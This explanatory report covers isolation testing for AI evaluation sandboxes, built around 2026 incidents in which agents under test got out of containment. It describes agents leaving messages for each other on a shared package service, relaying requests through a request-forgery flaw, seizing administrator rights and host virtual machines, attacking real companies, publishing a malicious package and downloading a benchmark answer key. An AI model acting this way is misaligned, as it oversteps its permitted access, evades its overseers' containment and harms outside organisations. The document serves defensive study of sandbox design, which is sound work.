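# Continuously testing the isolation of AI evaluation sandboxes

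## What an evaluation sandbox is meant to isolate

An evaluation sandbox is a computing environment in which testers let an AI agent run code while keeping it away from other systems. An agent is a language model working in a loop: the model writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. AI companies and outside evaluators test agents this way before release. Much of that testing concerns hacking, because a model that can break into computers needs different safeguards from one that cannot. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the British government's testing body) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations on the internet. The sandboxes had failed in different ways, except in one case where the sandbox had not failed.

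### Why the agent gets a shell, and loses its safeguards

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a flaw in a server has to let it try. The model needs a shell, where it can run typed commands, and usually many other tools. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists a shell, Python, a browser and package installation among the tools in the company's research containers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* supports providing a wide range of tools because evaluators find it hard to predict which ones a model will need in a long task, or how well it will use them. A hacking test may also need a small network of target machines, which AISI's *Sandboxing* lists as one use for a separate environment.

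The evaluator deliberately lets the agent run code inside the sandbox, an ability an ordinary intruder has to work for. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) builds its threat model on this point, so the only open question is whether the agent can get out.

An agent is "in" a sandbox in the sense that its commands take effect there, but the model runs outside it. Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, also sits outside the sandbox, where it calls the model and sends the model's commands in. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, divides its platform the same way, into a trusted "runner" that calls the model and an untrusted sandbox where the commands run.

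Companies normally ship a model with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Cyber evaluators often switch them off because a blocked answer measures the classifier rather than the model. OpenAI did so for ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to estimate the most its models could do. Anthropic follows the same practice, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that running without safeguards is safe only if the evaluators contain the evaluation properly. Anthropic's models did keep their safety training in those runs. In preliminary experiments after its incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than one percent of the rate under its lighter research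 prompts. When evaluators remove these protections, the sandbox has to prevent harm that several defences would normally help prevent.

### The layers, from the inside out

In *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, shayon (2026) complains that people use the word "isolated" loosely, applying it to containers, microVMs and WebAssembly modules even though these have different boundaries and fail differently. An evaluation sandbox usually stacks several layers, and it helps to ask what each one leaves shared.

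A **container** packages a program with its files and gives it a private view of processes, storage and network, but it still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Whenever a program opens a file or sends data, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. In an ordinary container, these requests go straight to the host's kernel, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*. Other sandboxes on that machine may depend on the same kernel. A program can also escape through weaknesses outside the kernel. Of the 18 container escapes in the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, six concern the kernel, eight the runtime software that creates containers, and four the orchestration software that starts containers and places them across many machines. The easiest were misconfigurations, such as a container with far too many privileges.

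A **user-space kernel** is a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, that sits between the container and the real one. gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts system calls and re-implements them, so an exploit written for the host's kernel hits gVisor's version instead. The project advertises on its own site that gVisor runs inside regular virtual machines, whereas microVMs need bare-metal hosts (gVisor, 2026). gVisor still runs on the shared host kernel, but a filter restricts the calls it can make. METR warns that some interfaces that an ordinary container locks down look wide open inside gVisor because gVisor emulates them, so a naive test will report a hole. A useful test checks whether anything reached the host.

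A **microVM** gives the sandbox a real kernel of its own, running on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, so that the agent cannot see the host's processes or files. An agent that takes over the microVM's kernel is still inside the microVM, although the hypervisor and the hardware are shared. Weaker layers are still used because stronger ones have drawbacks. For example, none of the hardened runtimes on METR's platform can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container, directly on the machine's own kernel.

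The **host** is the machine that runs all this, and METR's sandboxes share hosts. A host separates its sandboxes from those on other machines, but does little to separate them from each other once someone controls its kernel.

Hosts sit on a **cluster network**. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes one that denies traffic by default, so an unconfigured sandbox can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in its own run. The rules also block the internal addresses where machines get credentials from the cloud provider. Sandboxes still share the name-lookup service. Network rules and kernel boundaries are separate settings, so a task on METR's platform can run in an ordinary container with no internet access or behind gVisor with full internet access.

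The last component is the **outbound gateway**, through which any permitted traffic leaves. METR's gateway is a proxy outside the sandbox that allows traffic only to hosts on a list of approved destinations (an allowlist), and for most of those hosts it allows only requests that fetch something. It can also attach a password or key to an outgoing request, so that the sandbox never holds the secret. The gateway has much less control over what is sent to a permitted destination than over which destinations are permitted. METR points out that a fetch request can carry data out in its address or header.

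### Five properties in place of one word

There is no agreed way to carve this up. AISI sorts isolation along three axes (tooling, host and network), Docker lists five layers, and akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, has seven, among them data protection and monitoring, and argues that cyber evaluations need a whole ecosystem of controls and not a single sandbox. Those schemes say where the controls sit. A tester needs statements that can turn out false. OpenAI calls such statements security invariants; another name is isolation properties, and an evaluation sandbox needs at least these:

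- **No access to the host.** Nothing inside can read files or run processes on the machine underneath. Marchand and colleagues score an escape in just this way, by whether the agent has read a particular file on the host.
- **No direct egress.** Nothing inside can open a connection to the internet.
- **No indirect route.** No service that the sandbox may use will pass traffic onward. This covers package mirrors and caches, and also web search or code execution that the model's provider runs on its own servers. The sandbox's network rules do not govern those tools at all, and METR advises treating them as a grant of network access.
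- **No contact between runs.** One run cannot reach another over the network, or leave anything in shared storage for another to find.
- **No usable credentials inside.** The sandbox holds no password, key or token that works anywhere else. METR's platform rejects outright any evaluation whose configuration contains a key to the model.

An environment that passes one of these tests can still fail the others, and OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 is a clear example. Direct egress was closed, so a tester who checked only for a direct connection would have passed the environment. When an agent tried to reach the internet, the outbound controls blocked it. But the agent had already taken full control of the virtual machine beneath its container, and it then got out through an internal package service that it had permission to use. Agents in separate runs had been leaving each other messages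 on that service, and in the preceding weeks many workloads had held the same login to it.

### Three kinds of failure

The 2026 incidents all ended with an agent somewhere it should not have been, but they fall into three kinds.

*An opening left by mistake* is a path that the operators believe they have closed. In July, for example, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations from test machines that a misconfiguration had left online.

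A *sandbox escape* occurs when an agent gets past a boundary that was working. For example, OpenAI's agents used a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, to reach the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Harmful use of access granted on purpose* does not breach the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that were deliberately given internet access, one of which tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project.

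Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, warns against treating these incidents as repeats of the same escape, and adds a case that is harder to classify. A testing firm let its sandbox reach a list of sites for package maintenance. The list left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, downloaded the benchmark's answer key from there. Somebody chose the list, but presumably without the answer key in mind, so the case is closest to an opening left by mistake.

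The kinds matter because they call for different tests. A simple attempt to connect outward will find many openings left by mistake, but finding an unknown vulnerability takes a person or model actively attacking the boundary. An isolation test may find nothing wrong with access granted on purpose, since the agent can do harm while every boundary the evaluators intended holds. As METR puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

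### Why a check goes stale

If a sandbox passes a test of every property, the result applies only to the configuration and software tested, and to whatever the tester thought to try.

Settings are the first part of a sandbox to change, often for reasons unrelated to security. On a METR installation that normally uses microVMs for its strict level, a task that adds a storage volume runs under gVisor instead. The log records the change, but the evaluation still counts as strict. METR tells users to check the final configuration before assuming that even gVisor is in place.

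Software that hasn't changed can still turn out to be insecure. In 2024 the maintainers of runc, which creates containers on many systems, patched a flaw that let a specially built container reach the host's files. Hosts running the affected versions had been exposed before anyone published the flaw, whatever the result of their last test. Upgrades can also introduce new options that nobody has examined. METR's platform refuses any new sandbox setting until a person has reviewed it.

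When Marchand and colleagues first ran their benchmark, no model solved any task at the two hardest of its five levels. Within two months of publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had saturated it. Part of the gain came from a larger budget, since the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt and the earlier ones had 2.5 million, but a defender faces both the greater skill and the larger budget. AISI similarly says that it allowed internet access when the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

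The same problem appears in other forms in research on the execution security of coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey from July, sorts 39 papers into 17 categories and traces most of them to four root causes. One is authorisation "checked once and trusted forever", for example when a permission outlasts its subtask or a file changes between the check and the use. Rashidi applies this to permissions, files and tool registrations, not to isolation systems, but it seems fair to extend it to them, since a sandbox tested in March and still trusted in July has the same defect.

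Rashidi also names five gaps in the literature, including these three. Nobody has compared isolation systems with access-control systems on a shared benchmark. Designers do not retest their defences against bypasses already shown to work on real policies, although one study in the survey found that at least 69 percent of 1,709 real command blocklists were fragile. Research on stale checks is separate from research on the protocol agents use to discover tools, although that protocol has much the same fault.

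The other two gaps bear more directly on the 2026 incidents. No access-control paper in the survey deals with agents that use legitimate permissions to do things nobody asked for. In one experiment, the rate of such actions by Anthropic's coding agent rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent when the researchers deleted the sentence stating what the task covered. Every enforcement mechanism also assumes that its policy was written correctly, so this literature has no measure of how often policies contain the mistakes that leave openings. Rashidi infers these gaps from missing citations and missing shared tests in a collection that is not meant to be exhaustive, so relevant work may exist elsewhere. One of the collection's 39 papers is mainly about controlling outgoing network traffic.

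## Checking that a sandbox is sealed before each run

The simplest mistake in a sandbox policy is to leave open a network connection that everyone involved believes is closed. In 2026, this mistake let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attack real organisations from test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release.

### An open connection in Irregular's environment

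On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude got online from Irregular's environment, or while interacting with it, and then entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

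The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

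In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its first search had missed. An early Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, which brings the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, and found no other case as severe. The earliest known intrusion had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

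The parties describe the cause slightly differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner in one place and a misconfiguration that left machines online in another. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made internet access available unintentionally, and it blames "human oversight" for the fictional name that turned out to be real. CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, applies that phrase to the incidents as a whole and wrongly calls them escapes.

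OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed its own case on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). It also reports that an environment Irregular meant to isolate was misconfigured, and that a model mistook a real website for the fictional target. The model exploited a basic weakness in the site rather than a zero-day. The same post separately reports the AISI case, in which testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

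A similar incident involving Meta became public on 5 August. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Pardesi, Sultan and Dey report that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. They cite the news site The Information for the model's name, Muse Spark 1.1, and for the claim that the model altered the victim's internal systems.

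These accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its July incidents. A misunderstanding is also a different fault from a misconfiguration. If one side thinks an environment is supposed to be online and the other thinks it is sealed, the settings may match what their author intended, and checking them against that design would not reveal the problem.

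None of the accounts identifies which setting was wrong. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for a specific description of it. The senator also asked which isolation standards applied, whether Meta and its partner followed them, and whether anyone knew the task was solvable as designed.

### Comparing the settings with a written design

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. Under these practices, cyber evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through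 which programs call the model. The evaluator should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

Verifying a configuration means reading the settings in force, such as the network rules, the container type and the folders shared with the host, and comparing them with a statement of what they should be. The environment passes if they match. The check uses the final settings because they can differ from those requested, as on METR's platform.

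Anthropic and Irregular seem to have lacked such a written statement. Without one, two organisations can check the same environment against different ideas of what it should be. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up, assumptions and parameters with its customers, and OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on scope and isolation with outside testers.

Anthropic also looked for such mistakes in its own work by running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, on hacking and other subjects. Among evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic gives no number, so readers can't calculate a rate. Still, the models in this collection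 used misconfigurations and did not break through working boundaries, which is a good reason to check settings before worrying about exotic exploits.

However, a search of transcripts can only reveal an opening that some model used. In the July search, Anthropic also had to decide which runs could have been online before it could read them, and it missed some. A record of the network settings at the start of every run would have made those runs easier to identify.

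Reading the settings doesn't show whether the software enforces them, or whether a service that the design allows will pass traffic onward. A correct configuration can also become incorrect later. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and that the person making a change may not realise the system matters to security.

### Trying every way out

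A tester also has to try to get out of the sandbox, because settings that look correct may not work as intended. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations began is one of the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite of such tests in April 2025, more than a year before the companies disclosed these incidents. It addresses the risk of running code written by a model, a narrower concern than a roaming agent. Evaluation harnesses, the programs that run and score tests of AI models, often execute this code to score it. The researchers who do this may know little about how the underlying machine is configured, and some use their own laptops.

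SandboxEval consists of 51 short Python programs, each representing one thing that malicious code might do on a Linux machine. Nineteen gather information about the system, its folders and its files. Seventeen concern finding, changing or taking ownership of files, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven represent dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. The researchers also had small language models write versions of the tests, but on average only about 16 percent of the raw output was syntactically valid, so they used their handwritten ones.

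The test suite was run on an installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in containers under gVisor, as a user without administrator rights, and its network policy blocks all traffic except to a few addresses inside the cluster. Each test returned "accessed", "denied" or "unknown". Dyff denied every kind of outside communication in the suite, which covers pings, name lookups, web requests, file transfers, remote logins, email, text messages and cloud storage. All of these succeeded on a research laptop with no sandbox.

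SandboxEval counts a test as denied when the code fails to return the expected outcome, so a program that broke for an unrelated reason could look the same as one that a firewall stopped. A failed connection is good evidence that a path is closed only if the same attempt succeeds where the path is open, and the laptop provided that comparison.

Some of the results are also indirect. To avoid doing damage, Rabin and colleagues read the files' access rights and inferred what the code could have altered, instead of altering files. For the riskier network and system tests, they used substitute tests. For example, they reasoned that if connectivity is blocked, a request to a website will probably fail too. They acknowledge that none of these substitutes guarantees that the real operation would fail.

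The test suite has no overall pass mark. It lists what code in the container can reach, and someone who knows the sandbox's design has to decide whether each item should be reachable. For example, the code can usually read the time zone and the processor type, and it may need to. On Dyff, the tests also found thousands of files that the code could write to, all in the folders for temporary files and process information, and the team had to establish that none offered an easy route to the host.

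One web request from inside Irregular's environment would probably have shown that it wasn't sealed, since Anthropic describes the container in its first incident as having direct internet access. But it matters which machine sends the request. Anthropic writes that the misconfiguration affected the machines Claude accessed as part of the evaluation. In a hacking exercise, the agent is supposed to take over other machines, and a test from its starting container checks only that container.

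Testing direct connections also misses routes out through an intermediary. SandboxEval's network tests all target outside destinations. Dyff's policy leaves a few cluster addresses open because the orchestration software needs them, and no SandboxEval test checks whether any of those addresses will forward a request. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a service of that general kind.

A test at the start of a run can't detect later changes to the network. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the agent itself may change the network during that time. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster and used credentials they had found to create public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. This potentially exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet.

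### Keeping keys outside

Anthropic asks evaluators to keep the keys for the model's API outside the sandbox. A key inside would let any code there call the model without going through the evaluators' own program, and an intruder or an escaped agent could steal it. A tester checks for keys by searching the environment as the agent would see it, including its files, shared folders and environment variables, which are named values that the system gives to each program. The sandbox passes if the tester finds no credentials that work outside it.

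SandboxEval was most useful here. Dyff had blocked all of its outside communications, but the test that lists environment variables returned keys, network addresses and cryptographic hashes, which prompted a review of whether the container needed them. Rabin and colleagues don't report what the keys opened. The listing doesn't show whether a key is harmless or unlocks the whole platform; only someone who knows the platform can tell. The finding still shows that sealing the network and removing the credentials are separate jobs, even for developers who had taken care over both.

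Keeping a sandbox free of credentials also doesn't protect credentials exposed elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents got online, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. No search of the sandbox could have found these, because they had never been in it.

### Making sure the task can be solved

Evaluators can also give agents fewer reasons to leave the sandbox. Anthropic asks them to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because an agent whose target is offline or whose task is broken will often look for another way to finish. Two of its three July incidents began like that. Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target in the runs where it hit the company with the matching name, and could not reach it in the run where it scanned 9,000 other targets. In the January incident, according to Anthropic's summary, the model broke into outside systems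 after it could not abort its task.

Testers need to show that the target machines respond and that the flag can be reached from the starting point using only what the sandbox provides. A reference solution that still works would be enough. Failure by every model tried so far proves little about whether the task can be solved, since it may just be hard.

The best numbers on this come from OpenAI's investigation of the July incident. The ExploitGym paper had said that a fraction of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI went back to check. It found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had solved in many attempts. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised on the package service. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

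OpenAI calls these tasks a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox. That seems right, but the 198 presumably include some that are very difficult rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, so an agent given a long time on a hard but sound task may also probe its sandbox. Repairing or removing broken tasks would reduce the probing without ending it.

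On 8 May, for example, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked the internet, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. After working at it for a long time, the agent tried to compromise the package service to get outside the sandbox, but the isolation held. In another training task, an agent had to set the time on a post through an interface that had no such function. It explored its environment until it found a program running with full administrator rights, and used those rights instead.

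An evaluator who closes a connection should also recheck the tasks, because some of them may have depended on it. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee that every task has a proper solution at the scale of its training runs. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the training environments in its production mix during a month-long freeze that began in April. The problems included broken tasks, misconfiguration and tasks that models could cheat on. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed an automated flag as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in use longer than it should have.

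Anthropic has since built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, to see how models respond to a deliberately broken exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real internet. The results still suggest that newer models need a solvable task, or at least an acceptable way to give up.

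The check is awkward for the people who most need it, the designers of benchmarks meant to find the limit of a model's ability. These benchmarks have to include tasks that no current model can do, so the designers can't confirm that those tasks work by having a model solve them. They need a human or reference solution, which may take an expert some time to produce if the task is built around an unfamiliar vulnerability.

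### Checking that fictional names are free

Irregular's exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access a production database. Irregular invented the company's name. It says it typically checks that such names don't overlap with a real company or website, and that this one got through because the matching real domain was not widely known. The instructions gave the model the name and the simulated target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs, models kept to those addresses. In a handful, they targeted the real domain, which was poorly secured.

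To check for this, someone compares every invented company and domain in the scenario with real ones. The scenario passes if nothing matches, but it can later fail without anyone changing the evaluation, because people register new domains all the time. This check therefore has the clearest reason for repetition of all the published checks, and Irregular proposes revalidating names before each run and continuously.

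Similar names can be a danger as well as exact matches. Irregular reported a case in which a model ended up on a different site with a somewhat similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted there publicly. A search for identical names would have missed that site.

Anthropic's PyPI incident is an even harder case. A document inside the exercise told developers to install a package that did not exist on the public registry. A check for name clashes would have passed the name because nobody was using it. But an unused name is not necessarily safe on a registry where anyone can publish, and Claude claimed this one.

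The name check is a backup that matters only when the network is open, because a model in a sealed sandbox can't reach the real namesake, however closely it matches. The check takes little effort, and it would have removed the target in the case that Anthropic judged most damaging in July.

### Stating the boundary in the prompt

Anthropic told the models in each prompt that the sandbox had no internet access. This was false, and it gave the models a ready explanation for everything they then found online. Anthropic's practices now call for writing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

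The prompt should also list which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did so. AISI's prompt in the case with deliberate internet access named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but according to OpenAI it didn't say how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause.

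A reviewer can check all this by reading the prompt beside the configuration. How much it helps depends on the model. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Its behaviour did not change meaningfully when the environment looked more real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

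Anthropic has also revised its view of the false prompt's effect. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. An accurate prompt would have removed one excuse for the attacks but might not have prevented them.

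### Refusing to start when isolation is missing

A check is of little use if the run goes ahead regardless of the result. Engineers say a system "fails closed" if it stops when a protection is missing, and "fails open" if it carries on without it. An evaluation that fails closed never starts the agent if the sandbox can't be set up as designed.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember the right things from one session to the next. Later sessions depend on details that the agent could have learned only in earlier ones, so the scores are meaningless if it can look up the answers. Each agent works in its own container. If isolation is unavailable, the benchmark records an isolation failure instead of running the agent without it, and the analysis excludes that record.

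Singh learned to do this after an adversarial audit of the experiment's first version. The audit found that agents could read files outside their own task folder and that the model used for offline processing could start from the folder that held the whole project, so both could reach the hidden answers. Singh discarded that run as evidence and repeated the experiment in containers.

The paper then says the new arrangement guarantees that the container's filesystem holds no answers, reference solutions or records of earlier sessions. Singh explicitly does not claim network isolation. The container has an ordinary network connection because the agent software runs inside it and has to call a model hosted elsewhere. Only an instruction in the prompt discourages other uses of that connection. The container also needs a copy of the model's login credentials, which is read-only to prevent changes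 but can still be stolen. This sandbox fails the standard of Anthropic's partner practices on both the network and the credentials, and it would be a reckless place to test hacking. It may be adequate for a memory benchmark, and readers can judge that because the paper names the gaps.

Three acceptance tests support the part that Singh does claim, and all three passed. They confirmed that the answers, the reference solutions and the rest of the project were not visible from inside the container, and that neither the agent nor the offline model could read a test file planted outside. They also confirmed that both could still do their normal work, which is needed because a broken container would pass any test of what it cannot reach.

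Singh adds that the answers are still on the host, so the guarantee depends on the container's isolation, and that a future debugging change could expose them again by sharing an extra folder. The three tests could run automatically after any such change, although the paper reports them as an acceptance suite for the archived experiment, not as a check that must pass before every run.

### Time, realism and the case for an open connection

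Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation, the challenge confirmed solvable, and the tested model set to attack the sandbox beforehand. Irregular's own list of lessons adds rechecking names before each run. Its account also includes some practical objections to all this checking. Testing a model before release typically involves at least thousands of simulations, across several models and with varying parameters, and Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver.

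These demands take very different amounts of time and effort. A program can read the settings, attempt some outside connections and look up a list of names in very little time compared with a run that lasts ten hours or more. Establishing that a challenge is solvable takes more work, but most of it is done once per challenge, with a quick check later that the target machines are up. An extended attack on the sandbox could easily use up the whole 48 hours, so Anthropic suggests doing that at length before any evaluations begin. The short turnaround is a good reason not to do everything within the testing window, but it doesn't justify skipping a connection test.

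Irregular also points out that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and in logs full of hacking that the exercise called for. That explains why nobody spotted the attacks by reading logs. But the open connection was presumably there from the first turn of every run in an affected environment, whether or not the model used it, so a tester looking for it could have found it in any of those runs.

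Irregular also argues that a sealed sandbox can be the wrong place to test. Real attackers use the internet, so testing a model without it is less realistic and may lead evaluators to underestimate what the model could do for a criminal, which defeats the purpose of testing before release. Irregular concludes that controlled internet access is at times critical. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, and Anthropic has also called for a discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk. But it only supports access that evaluators choose and control. In these exercises the models were online by accident and their prompts said they were not, so the need for realism does not explain the failure.

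If a sandbox is meant to allow some network access, a successful connection no longer means that it has failed, so the tester needs a list of permitted destinations to check the connection against. Even a correct list doesn't settle what the model may do at those destinations. Under its practices, Anthropic handles such cases individually, working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope. This monitoring in effect replaces part of the protection that a closed network would provide.

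Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them, according to an anonymous source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). CyberScoop notes that the company has given few details of how it fixed the original problem, though it has promised a white paper on best practices.

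Two outside experts in the Semafor article disagree, at least in emphasis. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers it a matter of "basic control measures" to ensure that a model under test can't reach the internet. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, suspects that following every existing best practice would not be enough and that the field needs new ones. Mittelsteadt's view fits the accidental connection at Irregular better, since trying the connection would very probably have exposed the fault. Fredrikson's doubt applies more to an environment opened on purpose, where no published check yet defines a pass.

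## Indirect routes out through permitted services

A sandbox with no connection to the internet can usually still contact a few machines that its operators run. If one of those machines can contact the internet, and an agent can get it to send a request of the agent's choosing, the agent has a way out. The operators allowed both the connection from the sandbox to the machine and the connection from the machine to the internet.

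Such a service usually exists to provide software packages. An agent that writes code needs libraries, and most of them come from public registries such as PyPI. Operators who don't want sandboxes contacting PyPI directly run a package mirror, which downloads packages from the registries, keeps copies and serves them internally. The mirror must therefore accept requests from the sandbox and make outside requests that the sandbox isn't allowed to make. This is safe only as long as the mirror's software fetches nothing except packages.

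The main way this goes wrong is server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets someone make a server send a request to an address they choose. Because the request comes from the server, it has the server's network access and can reach the internet or internal systems that trust the server.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do once it gets there. In its example, an agent had permission to call a reservation service, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on. Permission to contact a package mirror has the same weakness. The operators intend to let the agent install packages, but the network rule allows anything that the mirror's software will do for a caller.

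### OpenAI's package service before July

OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. The containers got packages through Artifactory, a commercial JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI chose this design to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also use WebCache, a service that supplied internet content under central rules.

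Isolation was weak in two ways before any agent did anything wrong. By design, the sandbox contained a login that many workloads shared and that also worked outside the sandbox. Artifactory also does not isolate its users from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent could see which packages other agents were fetching before any of them had tried to communicate.

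The table sets the main events of 2026 against the properties that failed.

| Date | Event | Isolation property lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the package service | No contact between runs |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents | No contact between runs, now in active use |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | No indirect route |
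| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service | No usable credentials inside |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online | Known openings closed |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No indirect route; no contact between runs |
| 9 July | Two agents separately take over the virtual machines beneath their containers | No access to the host |
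| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | The harm is now outside OpenAI |

Direct egress does not appear in the table because the workloads never had it.

The file of 20 April seems to have done no harm, but it showed that one run could leave a file in shared storage for another to find. No agent used this to communicate until 12 May, when one in a training run needed a protein database file that its environment lacked. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the service found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents didn't have to exploit a vulnerability to build it, because the login that OpenAI had issued for installing packages also let them write files.

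On 26 May, agents used a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. OpenAI's timeline gives 26 May as the date when agents could relay requests to arbitrary outside hosts, but it lists the "first arbitrary-destination" request on 4 June. OpenAI's narrative supports the earlier date.

Agents in an unrelated workload found a second indirect route the same evening. They had permission to use WebCache, and through it they found publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens. They used one to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed their requests to other sites. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July intrusion, but it shows that a permitted site that runs other people's programs can become a relay to sites outside the allowlist.

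The flaws also gave agents access to the package service itself. On 12 June, a forged request reached one of its internal interfaces. On 26 June, agents exploited a separate flaw, in how the service renewed access tokens, to become its administrators, and they could soon run their own code on it. An alert led responders to the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI did not take the service offline until 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought it down.

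### The rebuilt service

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the paths with known flaws and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. A test of the repair that retried what had worked in May or June would probably have passed.

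Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent used the service to reach a public bug tracker. OpenAI attributes the July route to a separate, previously unknown vulnerability.

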